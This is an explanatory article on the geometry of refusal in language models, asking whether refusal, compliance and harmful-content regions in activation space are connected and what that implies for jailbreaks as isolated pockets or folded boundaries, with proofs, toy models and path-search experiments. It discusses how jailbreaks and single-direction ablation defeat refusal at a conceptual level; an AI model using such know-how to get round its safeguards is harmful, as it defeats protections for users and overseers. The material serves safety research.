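# Whether refusal and harmful-content regions in a language model's activation space are connected

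## Refusal, activation space and what it means for a region to be connected

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation and carry out requests. Its developers also train it to refuse some requests, mostly those that ask for help in causing harm. Between reading a request and writing the first word of a reply, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which largely determine whether it answers or refuses. A list of numbers is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The points that lead to refusal form a region of that space, which may be in one piece or several and may have holes.

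The shape of the refusing region matters for jailbreaks, which are rewordings or additions that make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. If the region surrounds small gaps where the model still answers, a jailbreak could work by reaching one of them, and developers could hope to close them one at a time. That approach is much less promising if the region has no gaps and ends at a long, irregular border.

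### From a prompt to a sequence of activations

A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table supplies a vector for each token, its embedding. The model then changes these vectors layer by layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer in two steps, where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ as layer $l$ begins:

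$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention term brings in information from the current position and all earlier ones. The MLP, a small neural network, works on one position at a time. Each layer adds both terms to the existing vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

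An activation is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one position, and activation space is the space of all such vectors. This space has many dimensions even in small models. For example, OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers, has 2,048 dimensions at each position.

Chat software wraps the user's words in a template, which puts a few fixed marker tokens between the request and the reply. Arditi and colleagues look for refusal at these post-instruction tokens, when the model has read the whole request but has not yet written anything.

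### How training produces refusal

Developers commonly teach refusal by fine-tuning a model on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, derived how training on one such pair changes the last activation. If the refusal opens with token $r$, the training loss on that token is $-\log p(r)$, and its gradient with respect to the activation is $-w_r + Wp$. Here $w_r$ is the unembedding vector for $r$, and $Wp$ is the average of all unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. A step down the gradient moves the activation towards $w_r$. When every refusal in the training set starts with the same apology, every step includes the same $w_r$ term, and the changes accumulate along a few directions.

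Labunets measures the piling-up with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads. For the opening tokens, it equals one divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 1 if all refusals start alike and 4 if four openings are equally common. In OLMo-2 1B, more varied openings went with higher stable ranks in the activation changes and with refusals that were harder to remove by deleting a single direction. This is a case study of one small model, and it found only partial overlap between the training updates and the finished refusal geometry. Still, it suggests that this geometry depends partly on the wording of the training data, as well as on the subject of harm.

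### The refusal, compliance and harmful-content regions

Suppose we set the activation at a fixed layer and token position to a vector $h$ and run the rest of the model. Let $p(h)$ be the probability that the reply is a refusal. The refusal region is the set of vectors with $p(h) \ge 1/2$. The compliance region is the set of vectors from which the model answers.

These two regions do not cover the whole activation space, because a model can also produce nonsense or nothing. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives an example unrelated to refusal. It attached 20 freely adjustable vectors to each of 30 prompts and tuned them towards an activation that makes the model write German. At normal strength, Qwen3-1.7B complied on 93% of the prompts. At double strength the rate fell to 70%, largely because the model returned empty outputs. In a refusal experiment, an empty output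 would be neither a refusal nor an answer, and counting it as either would put the border between the regions in the wrong place.

The refusal region at a single position also depends on the surrounding text, so strictly speaking each context has its own region. This is because later layers take input from the other positions as well as the one holding $h$.

The harmful-content region is the set of activations in which the model represents the request as harmful, whether or not it then refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that this region differs from the refusal region. They sorted plain requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them, then examined the harmful requests that it accepted and the harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for accepted harmful requests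 tended to group with those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers, they tended to group with those for other accepted requests.

They then pushed the activations of harmless requests along each of the two directions and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction makes models refuse, but it mostly left the answer at "No". So a model can refuse a request it represents as harmless or answer one it represents as harmful, and either region could be connected while the other is not.

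### Connected, convex, simply connected

A region drawn on paper is connected if a pen can move between any two of its points without leaving the region. Formally, a set $S$ is path-connected if, for any points $a$ and $b$ in $S$, there is a continuous path $\gamma: [0,1] \to S$ with $\gamma(0)=a$ and $\gamma(1)=b$. Mathematicians use "connected" alone for a slightly weaker condition, that the set cannot be split into two nonempty parts that are each open within it. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) states this weaker condition in a proof. The two conditions are equivalent for open sets in Euclidean space.

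Convexity is a stricter condition than connectedness. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, use the standard definition, under which a set is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. That is, for any $x$ and $y$ in the set and any $t$ between 0 and 1, $tx + (1-t)y$ is also in the set. A connected set is simply connected if every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. A component is a maximal connected piece of a set. A pocket is a component of the compliance region that refusal separates from the activations of ordinary benign prompts.

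| Region of the plane | Convex | Connected | Simply connected | Components of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Horseshoe | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| Ring | no | yes | no | 2 |
| Two separate discs | no | no | no | 1 |
| Endless straight strip | yes | yes | yes | 2 |

Suppose the model refuses in the ring and answers everywhere else, and benign prompts lie outside the ring. The disc in the middle is then a pocket. The strip is more surprising because it is convex and still cuts the plane in two. If the model refuses in the strip and benign prompts all lie to its left, everything to its right is an infinitely large pocket. So knowing that the refusal region is convex would not settle whether the compliance region is connected.

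A drawing on paper is also misleading because "simply connected" amounts to "one piece with no holes" only in the plane. In three dimensions, the rubber of a tennis ball is simply connected, since any loop in it can slide around the hollow and shrink to a point, but the rubber still seals off the hollow. A doughnut is not simply connected, although it seals off nothing. In a space with thousands of dimensions, anyone looking for pockets therefore has to count the pieces of the compliance region rather than look for loops in the refusal region.

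A single unbroken path of refusals proves that two refused points belong to the same component, but proving that they belong to different components requires ruling out every path between them, including paths through dimensions nobody thought to check. Two separate patches of refusal on a line or a plane through activation space may well be parts of one region, just as a straight line across a horseshoe meets it in two separate segments.

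### Four candidate shapes

If the refusal region is a **half-space with a flat boundary**, the model refuses an activation $h$ when $w \cdot h \ge b$, for some fixed vector $w$ and number $b$. The refusal region and its complement are then both convex. Experiments with a single refusal direction (a vector whose addition induces refusal and whose removal suppresses it) bring this picture to mind. It makes the most specific predictions of the four. Every jailbreak has to lower $w \cdot h$, and a large enough push along $-w$ stops the refusal from any starting point. Any weighted average of two refused activations also gets a refusal, and any weighted average of a jailbroken activation and a benign one gets an answer.

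If refusal is disconnected, the model might have one refusal region for weapons and another for fraud, each surrounded by activations that lead it to comply. A straight line from a refused weapons request to a refused fraud request would pass through activations at which the model answers. Harmful requests unlike anything in the training data would fall outside these regions, so the model would answer them even without adversarial effort. Repairing one region would leave the others unchanged.

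Categories of harm can be easy to tell apart and still be adjacent parts of one connected region, just as a line across a disc separates its left half from its right. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a linear readout of the last prompt token separates ten categories of harm well, with an average score of 0.937, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This result does not establish that the categories occupy disconnected regions.

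The refusal region could contain enclosed pockets of compliance. An old account of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them, similarly places those inputs in small isolated pockets. Any continuous path from a jailbroken activation in such a pocket to ordinary benign activations would cross the refusal region. If the pockets are small, a slight random push should be enough to restore refusal. Developers would have to repair each pocket separately, but they could work through a list of them.

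The refused and answered regions could each be connected but share a folded boundary, like two combs with interlocking teeth in the plane. Each comb is in one piece, and almost every point of either lies close to the other. From nearly any refused activation, a small change in the right direction would make the model answer, while a random change of the same size would usually miss the thin teeth of the answered region. A path of answered activations would connect the jailbroken state to benign ones. More safety training would move the boundary, but the refused region would have no enclosed gaps to fill.

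Pockets and folds are the hardest pair to tell apart. Close to a refused point, the tip of a tooth looks just like a pocket, and a flat slice through a tooth can show a patch of compliance surrounded by refusal. The only way to distinguish them is to check whether a path leads back to benign activations without crossing refusal. Real models may also mix the shapes, with islands that have folded boundaries, or with a boundary that is nearly flat where most prompts fall and heavily folded elsewhere.

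### Connected in which space?

Restricting the question to the activations that prompts produce does not work, because those activations are finitely many separate points. There are finitely many prompts, since a model's vocabulary and maximum prompt length are both finite. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, and this one is not zero everywhere because at least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different activations. Randomly initialized weights therefore give them different activations with probability one, and gradient descent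 preserves this. Billions of tests on six models found no two prompts with the same activation.

The activations of real prompts are therefore a finite set of separate points. A continuous path within such a set can't leave its starting point, so each refused prompt's activation is its own connected component. This is true of any model, however well or badly trained, so it can't be used to judge safety. There are three ways to ask a more useful question.

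One can ask whether the regions are connected within the whole of activation space, including vectors that no prompt produces. That question is well posed, but its answer covers many vectors that never occur when people use the model. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a typical steering vector to a model's activations almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces. They call any point that no prompt produces a "hole", a term easily confused with "pocket". The model may refuse or answer at a hole.

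Their result also concerns exact matches only. A dart thrown at a ruler almost surely misses every millimetre mark, yet it always lands within half a millimetre of one, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of near matches to future work. (Both theorems treat activations as real numbers. Computers round, so "continuous path" is an idealization in any case.)

The second option is to let the input embeddings vary continuously, since the model computes with these vectors and not with the tokens themselves. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), small adjustments to the embeddings reliably turned models towards safe outputs, while the nearest token at every position stayed the same. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a standard transformer stack can produce every output vector if its input embeddings are unrestricted. A layer that normalizes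 its input computes $g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$, where the first term is bounded. To reach a target $y$, one needs an $x$ equal to $y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. That expression maps a large enough ball into itself, so such an $x$ exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. As Jiang and Haghtalab point out, their result does not carry over to typed prompts.

Suppose the model's first output token decides what counts as refusal, and all positions vary together. Every state at a later layer then comes from some choice of embeddings, and a continuous map sends connected sets to connected sets. So if the refusing embeddings form one connected piece, the refusing states at every later layer do too. More generally, the number of pieces can fall with depth but cannot rise.

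The remaining option is to take a sample of real activations and join those that are close. The answer then depends on what counts as close. For example, points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6 form two groups if links can be up to length 1, but one group if links can be up to length 3. Tětková and colleagues link each point to its ten nearest neighbours, and warn that too few links break a sample apart while too many bias the paths through it. Persistent homology avoids fixing a scale by recording the scales at which pieces appear and merge. It is one of the tools surveyed in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023). None of these methods tests what the model does between the sampled points. To test that, Tětková and colleagues take ten evenly spaced points on the segment between two activations of the same class, feed each one through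 the rest of the network, and count how many keep the class.

### Which layer, which token, which refusal

Results from different layers and token positions describe different spaces, and researchers rarely choose the same layers and positions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, chose them separately for each model by validation. They read and changed activations at layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 14 in Qwen-7B. In Llama-3-8B, they added refusal at layer 16 but removed it using a direction taken from an earlier token at layer 12. These choices can change the results a good deal. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers, roughly 20 to 28. Someone who looked only at layer 12 could reasonably conclude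 that harmfulness and refusal are the same thing.

Studies differ in what they count as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". They note that this phrase check does not show whether the reply is coherent or harmful, so they add a second score from a classifier that judges harmfulness. Under the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that a model which answers "No" to a yes-or-no question has not declined anything. The reply conceded that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting refusal words. Models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues include refusals of requests that are too vague to answer or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for their eleven sets of refusals typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6,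 where 1 would mean the same direction. A refusal region that includes "I can't open that file" could have a different shape from one that covers only refusals of harmful requests.

Newer training makes the boundary between refusing and answering less clear. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, write that OpenAI's models had traditionally learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, which works poorly for requests that have both innocent and dangerous uses. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced training that rewards the most helpful reply within safety limits, which may answer only part of the request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move towards refusals that give reasons and offer alternatives. A judge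 who must label such replies "refused" or "answered" therefore decides part of where the boundary lies.

In one case, the shape of the refusal region can be proved from the layer and the definition of refusal, without an experiment. Tětková and colleagues prove that a classifier's decision regions are always convex in the last layer, because the final step is linear. The same holds for a language model if refusal means that one particular opening token gets at least half the probability. If refusal means that two opening tokens together get at least half, the region can be non-convex. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two tokens' scores relative to a single rival token, so that the model refuses when $e^a + e^b \ge 1$. The points $(0,-10)$ and $(-10,0)$ both give refusals, but their midpoint, $(-5,-5)$, gives an answer. The refusal region is therefore not convex, although it is still connected.

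## What the mathematics of neural networks permits

At a language model's last layer, much of the refusal region's shape follows from how the model computes token scores. At earlier layers, where most experiments on refusal take place, the known theorems don't guarantee that the region is connected or free of pockets. Regions can be proved connected for some neural networks, but only ones much narrower than a transformer, the architecture behind today's chat models.

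### One opening token, then several

The last step of a language model gives each token $k$ a score $a_k(h) = w_k \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final activation and $w_k$ is the token's unembedding vector. Suppose token $k$ has the highest score at two activations, $A$ and $B$. At a point on the segment between them, its lead over any other token $j$ is a weighted average of its leads at the two ends:

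$$(a_k - a_j)(\lambda A + (1-\lambda)B) = \lambda\,(a_k - a_j)(A) + (1-\lambda)\,(a_k - a_j)(B)$$

Both leads are positive, so their average is positive and token $k$ still has the highest score. Tětková and colleagues use this argument to prove that each class has a convex region at the last layer. Most language models also normalize the activation just before this step. If the normalization only rescales the vector and multiplies each entry by a fixed gain, the region before normalization is also convex, because rescaling does not change which token has the highest score.

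But a refusal can begin with different tokens. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token and $m$ different tokens begin refusals, the refusal region is a union of $m$ convex sets. It has at most $m$ connected components, and it can have more than one.

Take a toy model with four tokens and a two-dimensional final activation $(x, y)$. Two tokens open refusals: "I" (as in "I can't") with score $x$, and "Sorry" with score $-x$. The other two open answers: "Sure" with score $y$, and "Here" with score $-y$. The probability of a refusal is

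$$\frac{e^{x}+e^{-x}}{e^{x}+e^{-x}+e^{y}+e^{-y}} = \frac{\cosh x}{\cosh x + \cosh y}$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $|x| > |y|$. So the refusals fill two opposite wedges, with "I" on the right and "Sorry" on the left. At $(2,1)$ and $(-2,1)$ the model refuses with probability 0.71. At their midpoint, $(0,1)$, that falls to 0.39 and the model answers.

At the origin, all four tokens tie and the probability of refusal is exactly one half. If a tie counts as a refusal, the two refusal wedges touch at that point and a path can cross between them. A small change to the scores removes this ambiguity. Adding 0.1 to the scores of "Sure" and "Here" opens a gap about 0.9 wide between the wedges, so the refusal region is in two pieces. Adding 0.1 to "I" and "Sorry" instead merges the wedges across the origin and splits the compliance region in two, with "Sure" above and "Here" below. If ordinary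 benign prompts all lie in the upper piece, the lower piece is a pocket, even with this simple last step.

The toy model gives its two refusal tokens exactly opposite vectors, which seems unlikely in a real model because the tokens serve the same purpose. Two token regions meet wherever their tokens tie for the highest score. If all the unembedding vectors were linearly independent, any combination of scores would be possible, including a tie between "I" and "Sorry" above every other token. But real vocabularies have many more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so the vectors can't all be independent. Anyone with an open model's weights could still use linear programming to look for such a tie, and so check whether the refusal tokens' regions meet. The search would have to exclude the zero vector, where every score is zero.

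### Pulling the region back to earlier layers

The refusal region at an earlier layer is the preimage of the one at the last layer, the set of activations that the remaining layers carry into it. A continuous map can merge separate pieces but cannot split a connected one, so one piece at the last layer can correspond to several at an earlier layer. For example, the numbers from 1 to 4 form one interval, but the numbers whose squares lie in that interval form two, from $-2$ to $-1$ and from 1 to 2.

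Squaring sends $-2$ and 2 to the same place, but a map doesn't have to merge points like this for a connected region to have a disconnected preimage. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) give an example in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*. Their map sends each number $x$ to the point $(-x^3, x^3)$, which lays the number line along a diagonal of the plane. A connected but curved region of the plane can cross that diagonal twice, with a gap between the crossings, so its preimage is two separate intervals.

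Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem that different prompts almost surely produce different activations does not show whether these regions are connected. The theorem covers a finite list of prompts, but parts of a transformer can map different continuous vectors to the same output. For example, plain layer normalization gives $h$ and $2h$ the same output. Even if a map never did this, the preimage of a connected region could be disconnected.

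In Nguyen and colleagues' example, the outputs fill only a thin part of the space. Jiang and Haghtalab showed that the outputs of a standard transformer block cover the whole space when the inputs at all positions are free to vary. Every region at the last layer therefore has a preimage at each earlier layer, but that preimage can be disconnected even when the region is connected. For example, the function $x^3 - 3x$ takes every real value, but the numbers it maps into the interval from $-1$ to $1$ form three separate intervals.

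A layer that adds $f(h)$ to $h$ has a continuous inverse if any change in $h$ changes $f(h)$ by at most some fixed fraction, below one, of that change. Such a layer cannot send two different activations to the same point, and it does not change the number of connected pieces in a region. Ordinary training does not enforce this limit on $f$.

### Networks narrow enough to guarantee one piece

Nguyen and colleagues asked when a region survives the whole trip back to the input in one piece. They studied feedforward networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to every entry. Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $n_1, \dots, n_{L-1}$ the numbers of units in the hidden layers. Their theorem has three assumptions:

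- The layers never get wider: $d \ge n_1 \ge \dots \ge n_{L-1}$.
- Every hidden weight matrix has full rank, so no layer discards more dimensions than its width requires.
- The activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value.

Every decision region, the set of inputs that the network assigns to one class, is then connected.

The proof works backwards from the last hidden layer, where each class has a convex region. Undoing the activation function keeps the region connected because the function has a continuous inverse. Undoing the matrix replaces each point with the flat set of all inputs that map to it, such as a point, a line or a plane. These sets are parallel copies of one another, so if the original points form a connected region, the sets together do too. The same two steps work at every layer.

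The third assumption holds for leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small positive constant $\alpha$. It fails for plain ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Nguyen and colleagues show that the theorem needs all three assumptions, with a network on the plane that breaks each in turn:

| Assumption broken | Units per layer | Activation function | Region of one class |
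|---|---|---|---|
| Layers never get wider | 2-1-2-2 | leaky ReLU | $x_1+x_2 > 2$ or $x_1+x_2 < -4$ |
| Full rank | 2-2-2 | leaky ReLU | $x_1 > 1$ or $x_1 < -1$ |
| Activation takes every real value | 2-2-2-2 | ReLU | one piece with $x_2 < 1$, another with $x_2 > 4$ |

The 2-1-2-2 network has no layer wider than its input, yet its region is in two pieces. The theorem therefore requires more than "no layer wider than the input", which is how people often shorten it. The result can fail if a network narrows to one unit and then widens again. The full-rank assumption is much milder, since matrices that violate it have measure zero and training is very unlikely to produce one.

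The guarantee of connected regions also fails when a hidden layer has one more unit than the network has inputs. In a network with $d$ inputs, a hidden layer of $d+1$ leaky ReLU units can receive $x_1, -x_1, x_2, \dots, x_d$. The outputs of the first two units add up to $(1-\alpha)|x_1|$, so the next layer can pick out the points where $|x_1|$ exceeds some threshold, which form two separate half-spaces. Training can also produce disconnected regions. When Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks on a two-dimensional problem with a disconnected class, two hidden units produced a roughly straight boundary and three produced disconnected regions.

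Nguyen and colleagues argue that guaranteed connectedness invites attacks. They took one handwritten digit 1 and rotated it. Images within 5 degrees of the original formed a "red" class, and images turned by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction formed a "blue" class, so the blue class should occupy two separate regions. Their network had 784 hidden units, one for each pixel, which is narrow enough for the theorem to apply. It made no errors on the training images, so some path of inputs labelled blue had to join the two tilts. They found one that ran through a slightly altered red image, which the network labelled blue with high confidence, and they checked 10,000 points on each of the path's two straight segments. The altered image is an adversarial example that an attacker can reach without leaving the blue region. A jailbreak could have the same geometry if it lay on a path between two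 kinds of benign request.

### Narrow networks with ReLU

*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) proves a weaker result for networks that use ReLU or any continuous, strictly monotonic activation function. If no layer, including the output layer, is wider than the input, then every connected component of every decision region is unbounded. A region may still have several components. The result does not require full-rank weight matrices.

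In $d$ dimensions, $d$ flat boundaries cannot enclose a region. In the plane, for example, it takes at least three lines. A narrow network never has enough boundaries, so it cannot form the small sealed pockets described in the old account of adversarial examples.

Beise and colleagues tested this on points from two concentric spheres, where a perfect classifier has to close a boundary around the inner one. They trained networks with 1, 2 or 10 layers on inputs of 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions, repeating each combination 100 times. Only networks of width $d+1$ ever classified the whole test set correctly. On standard image sets such as handwritten digits, however, they found no such threshold, and networks much narrower than the input fitted every training image. Being unable to close off a region apparently matters little on those tasks.

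Both theorems are also limited because they describe the whole infinite space, while real inputs occupy a bounded part of it. The same limitation applies in activation space. Beise and colleagues built a narrow network whose region is in two pieces within a square, and they note that the construction adapts to leaky ReLU. For leaky ReLU networks that meet the earlier theorem's conditions, any such pieces must connect outside the square. A path that exists only far beyond the activations that prompts produce would be of little use in determining whether a jailbreak lies in an isolated pocket.

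### Why transformers escape these theorems

Jiang and Haghtalab give a formula for a block in a GPT-style transformer. With simpler labels, its second half turns an activation $h$, taken after attention, into

$$h + v + W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{GeLU}\big(u + W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{LN}(h)\big)$$

Here LN is layer normalization, and $u$ and $v$ are constant vectors. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the $d$ numbers of the residual stream to $d'$ inner units, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps them back to $d$. Usually $d'$ is several times $d$, often four times, so each block widens before it narrows, which violates a condition of both theorems. The condition still fails if all positions vary together, because that multiplies both widths by the same number. The activation function, GeLU, also violates a condition of both theorems because it is not monotonic. As its input increases from large negative values,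 its output first falls slightly further below zero and then rises.

Even a transformer with very few inner units would escape this restriction, because the formula adds $h$ unchanged. This term, the skip connection, carries the whole residual stream past the inner layer. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that an ordinary feedforward network can imitate a skip connection with extra units that pass values along. By that count, a block with $d'$ inner units has width $d + d'$, so one inner unit is enough to reach $d+1$.

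In *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator*, Lin and Jegelka (2018) trained networks to separate a disc from a surrounding ring, with an empty band between the two. Fully connected networks with two units per layer failed at every depth they tried. Networks with skip connections and one inner unit per block learned a closed boundary around the disc once they had two or more blocks. Lin and Jegelka also proved that, with enough blocks, such networks can approximate any integrable function with arbitrarily small average error. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018) gives similar examples for ordinary networks, including one with six hidden layers of two units that learned an unbounded boundary and one with a single hidden layer of three units that learned a bounded boundary.

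The architecture allows the refusal region to have almost any shape. As *Implicit Hypersurface Approximation Capacity in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) recounts, deep ReLU networks of width $d+1$ can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain. Such a function could be positive on a horseshoe, on a dozen separate regions or on a shell around a hollow. A trained chat model need not have a refusal region with any of these shapes. It could have learned a single flat boundary, and only measurements can show which shape it learned.

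There is a ceiling on the number of pieces, but it is too high to be useful. Gharesifard (2026), in *On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets*, considered feedforward networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, and bounded the number of components and holes in the region where the output is at least zero. For a network with $L$ hidden layers and $N$ hidden tanh units in total, set $R = 2N$. The bound is

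$$2^{R(R-1)/2}\; C\; \big(d + \min\{d,R\}(1+2L)\big)^{d+R}$$

where $C$ depends on the domain but not on the weights, so no amount of training can exceed it. For two inputs and one layer of three tanh units, this comes to $2^{39}C$, or about 550 billion times $C$. Gharesifard notes that the bound has to cover every possible choice of weights and does not describe typical trained networks. It also doesn't cover attention.

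### Convex refusal regions and slabs

Suppose experiments showed that a model's refusal region was convex. Could there still be pockets? In two or more dimensions, the activations outside a convex refusal region form one piece unless the region is a slab, meaning everything between two parallel flat boundaries. (The endless strip is the two-dimensional case.)

To see why, call the refusal region $C$ and take two activations outside it. Because $C$ is convex and includes its border, a flat boundary separates each activation from $C$, so each lies in a half-space that contains no refusals. If the two half-spaces overlap, a path through the overlap can connect the activations without entering $C$. They fail to overlap only if their boundaries are parallel and $C$ lies between them.

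In that case, we can move the two boundaries towards each other as far as possible without either half-space including a refusal. If $C$ fills the whole gap between them, it is a slab that separates the two sides. Otherwise, some point in the gap is not a refusal, and it also lies in a half-space free of refusals. The boundary of this half-space cannot be parallel to the other two, because then one of them could have been moved further. The half-space therefore overlaps both outer ones and connects them.

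For the refusal region to be a slab, refusal would have to depend on a single number, $w \cdot h$, and the model would have to stop refusing when that number was either too low or too high. The second condition could hold, since a large enough push in any direction tends to break a model. But a broken model produces nonsense rather than answers, and the argument shows only that the non-refusing activations are connected, so incoherent output could still divide the compliance region. The argument also doesn't limit the length of the path connecting two non-refusing activations. A slab with a small piece missing at its far edge no longer separates its two sides, but the path through that gap might lie well outside the activations a prompt can produce.

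Some defences fit a convex polytope, a region with flat faces, to the safe activations. A convex region is always in one piece, so the polytope cannot represent a separate pocket of safe activations even if the language model has one.

### Loops, holes and pockets

A refusal region can be simply connected and still seal off part of the space, as the rubber of a tennis ball does. Suppose a model refuses everywhere in three-dimensional space except inside two separate balls. The refusal region is simply connected, but if all ordinary benign prompts lie in one ball, the other ball is a pocket cut off from them.

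Topologists count different kinds of hole with Betti numbers. As *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) explains them, $\beta_0$ counts components, $\beta_1$ counts circular holes and $\beta_2$ counts enclosed cavities. Here are four refusal regions in three-dimensional space:

| Where the model refuses | $\beta_0$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | Components of the rest |
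|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere except one ball | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everywhere except two balls | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Everywhere except an endless rod | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In an endless slab | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A loop around the rod cannot shrink to a point, yet the activations inside the rod are all connected and there is no pocket. With the two balls, every loop can shrink to a point, but there may be a pocket.

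The mismatch gets worse as dimensions are added. In $n$ dimensions a sealed ball shows up in $\beta_{n-1}$, so in the 2,048-dimensional residual stream of OLMo-2 1B it would show up in $\beta_{2047}$, which is far beyond what anyone can estimate from samples. The slab has the same Betti numbers as a single point, so no Betti number of the refusal region would reveal the unbounded pocket behind it. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) reports filling in loops within the regions of trained classifiers, but a region could pass every such test and still seal off a pocket.

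## Tracing paths through the decision regions of trained classifiers

A transformer can in principle have a refusal region of almost any shape, so the shape a model has learned has to be measured. The most direct test of connectedness is to pick two points in a region and look for a path between them that stays inside it. Researchers have mostly run this test on image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Each picture is a point in pixel space, with one coordinate for each colour value of each pixel. The decision region of the label "puma" contains photographs of pumas and also many points that look like noise to a person, because the network gives every point some label.

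### Finding a path between two images

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, asked whether each label has one large region or many small scattered ones. Their search procedure starts from two images with the same label and tries to link them by a chain of straight segments:

1. Take the midpoint of the two images, which is an even blend of both.
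2. If the network gives the midpoint a different label, move it the shortest distance that restores the original one.
3. Check sample points on the segment from the first image to the midpoint, and on the segment from the midpoint to the second image. If they all have the right label, stop.
4. Otherwise, run the whole procedure again on each of the two segments and join the results.

The second step uses the same kind of small, deliberate change that produces an adversarial example, except that here it restores a label.

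If the region is in two pieces, this search never succeeds. Suppose the region consists of the numbers from $-2$ to $-1$ and from 1 to 2, and the search starts from $-1.5$ and $1.5$. The midpoint is 0, which has the wrong label, so the procedure moves it to one of the two nearest points in the region, say 1. The segment from $-1.5$ to 1 still crosses the gap. Its midpoint, $-0.25$, moves to $-1$, which leaves a segment from $-1$ to 1. Its midpoint is 0, which again moves to $-1$ or 1, so the same segment remains and the search repeats this step forever.

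The search can also fail when a path exists. Suppose a region is shaped like a deep horseshoe, with its arms as far apart as those two intervals and its bend a long way below. If the search starts from two points high on opposite arms, each midpoint moves to one of the arms, because they are much closer than the bend. The search then circles as before, even though the region is connected. A successful search therefore shows that two images are connected and that the detour between them is probably not long, but a failed search doesn't show that the region is disconnected.

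Fawzi and colleagues ran the search on CaffeNet, a network trained to sort the photographs of the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. They tried three kinds of pair, with 1,000 pairs of each. One end was always a photograph that the network had not trained on. The other end was one of these:

- another such photograph with the same label
- a photograph that the network had labelled differently, altered so that it received the first one's label
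- an image of random noise, altered in the same way

The search found a path for all 3,000 pairs, and the paths were close to straight. The second kind of pair is the most relevant to jailbreaks because it involves adversarial examples. A photograph that looks nothing like a puma, but that the network classifies as a puma after a small alteration, was connected to ordinary photographs of pumas. *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*, the version of the study published in 2018, also concludes that each label has a connected region.

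If 1% of the photographs with a given label were in a separate piece of the region, about 2% of random pairs would have one photograph in that piece and one outside it, so around 20 of the 1,000 searches between ordinary photographs should have failed. The searches could easily have missed a piece that held only one photograph in several thousand, or none. The adversarial pairs extend the test to places where photographs don't occur, but only to those that one kind of alteration reaches. The search also checks labels only at sample points, so a path could jump a very thin gap between two of them.

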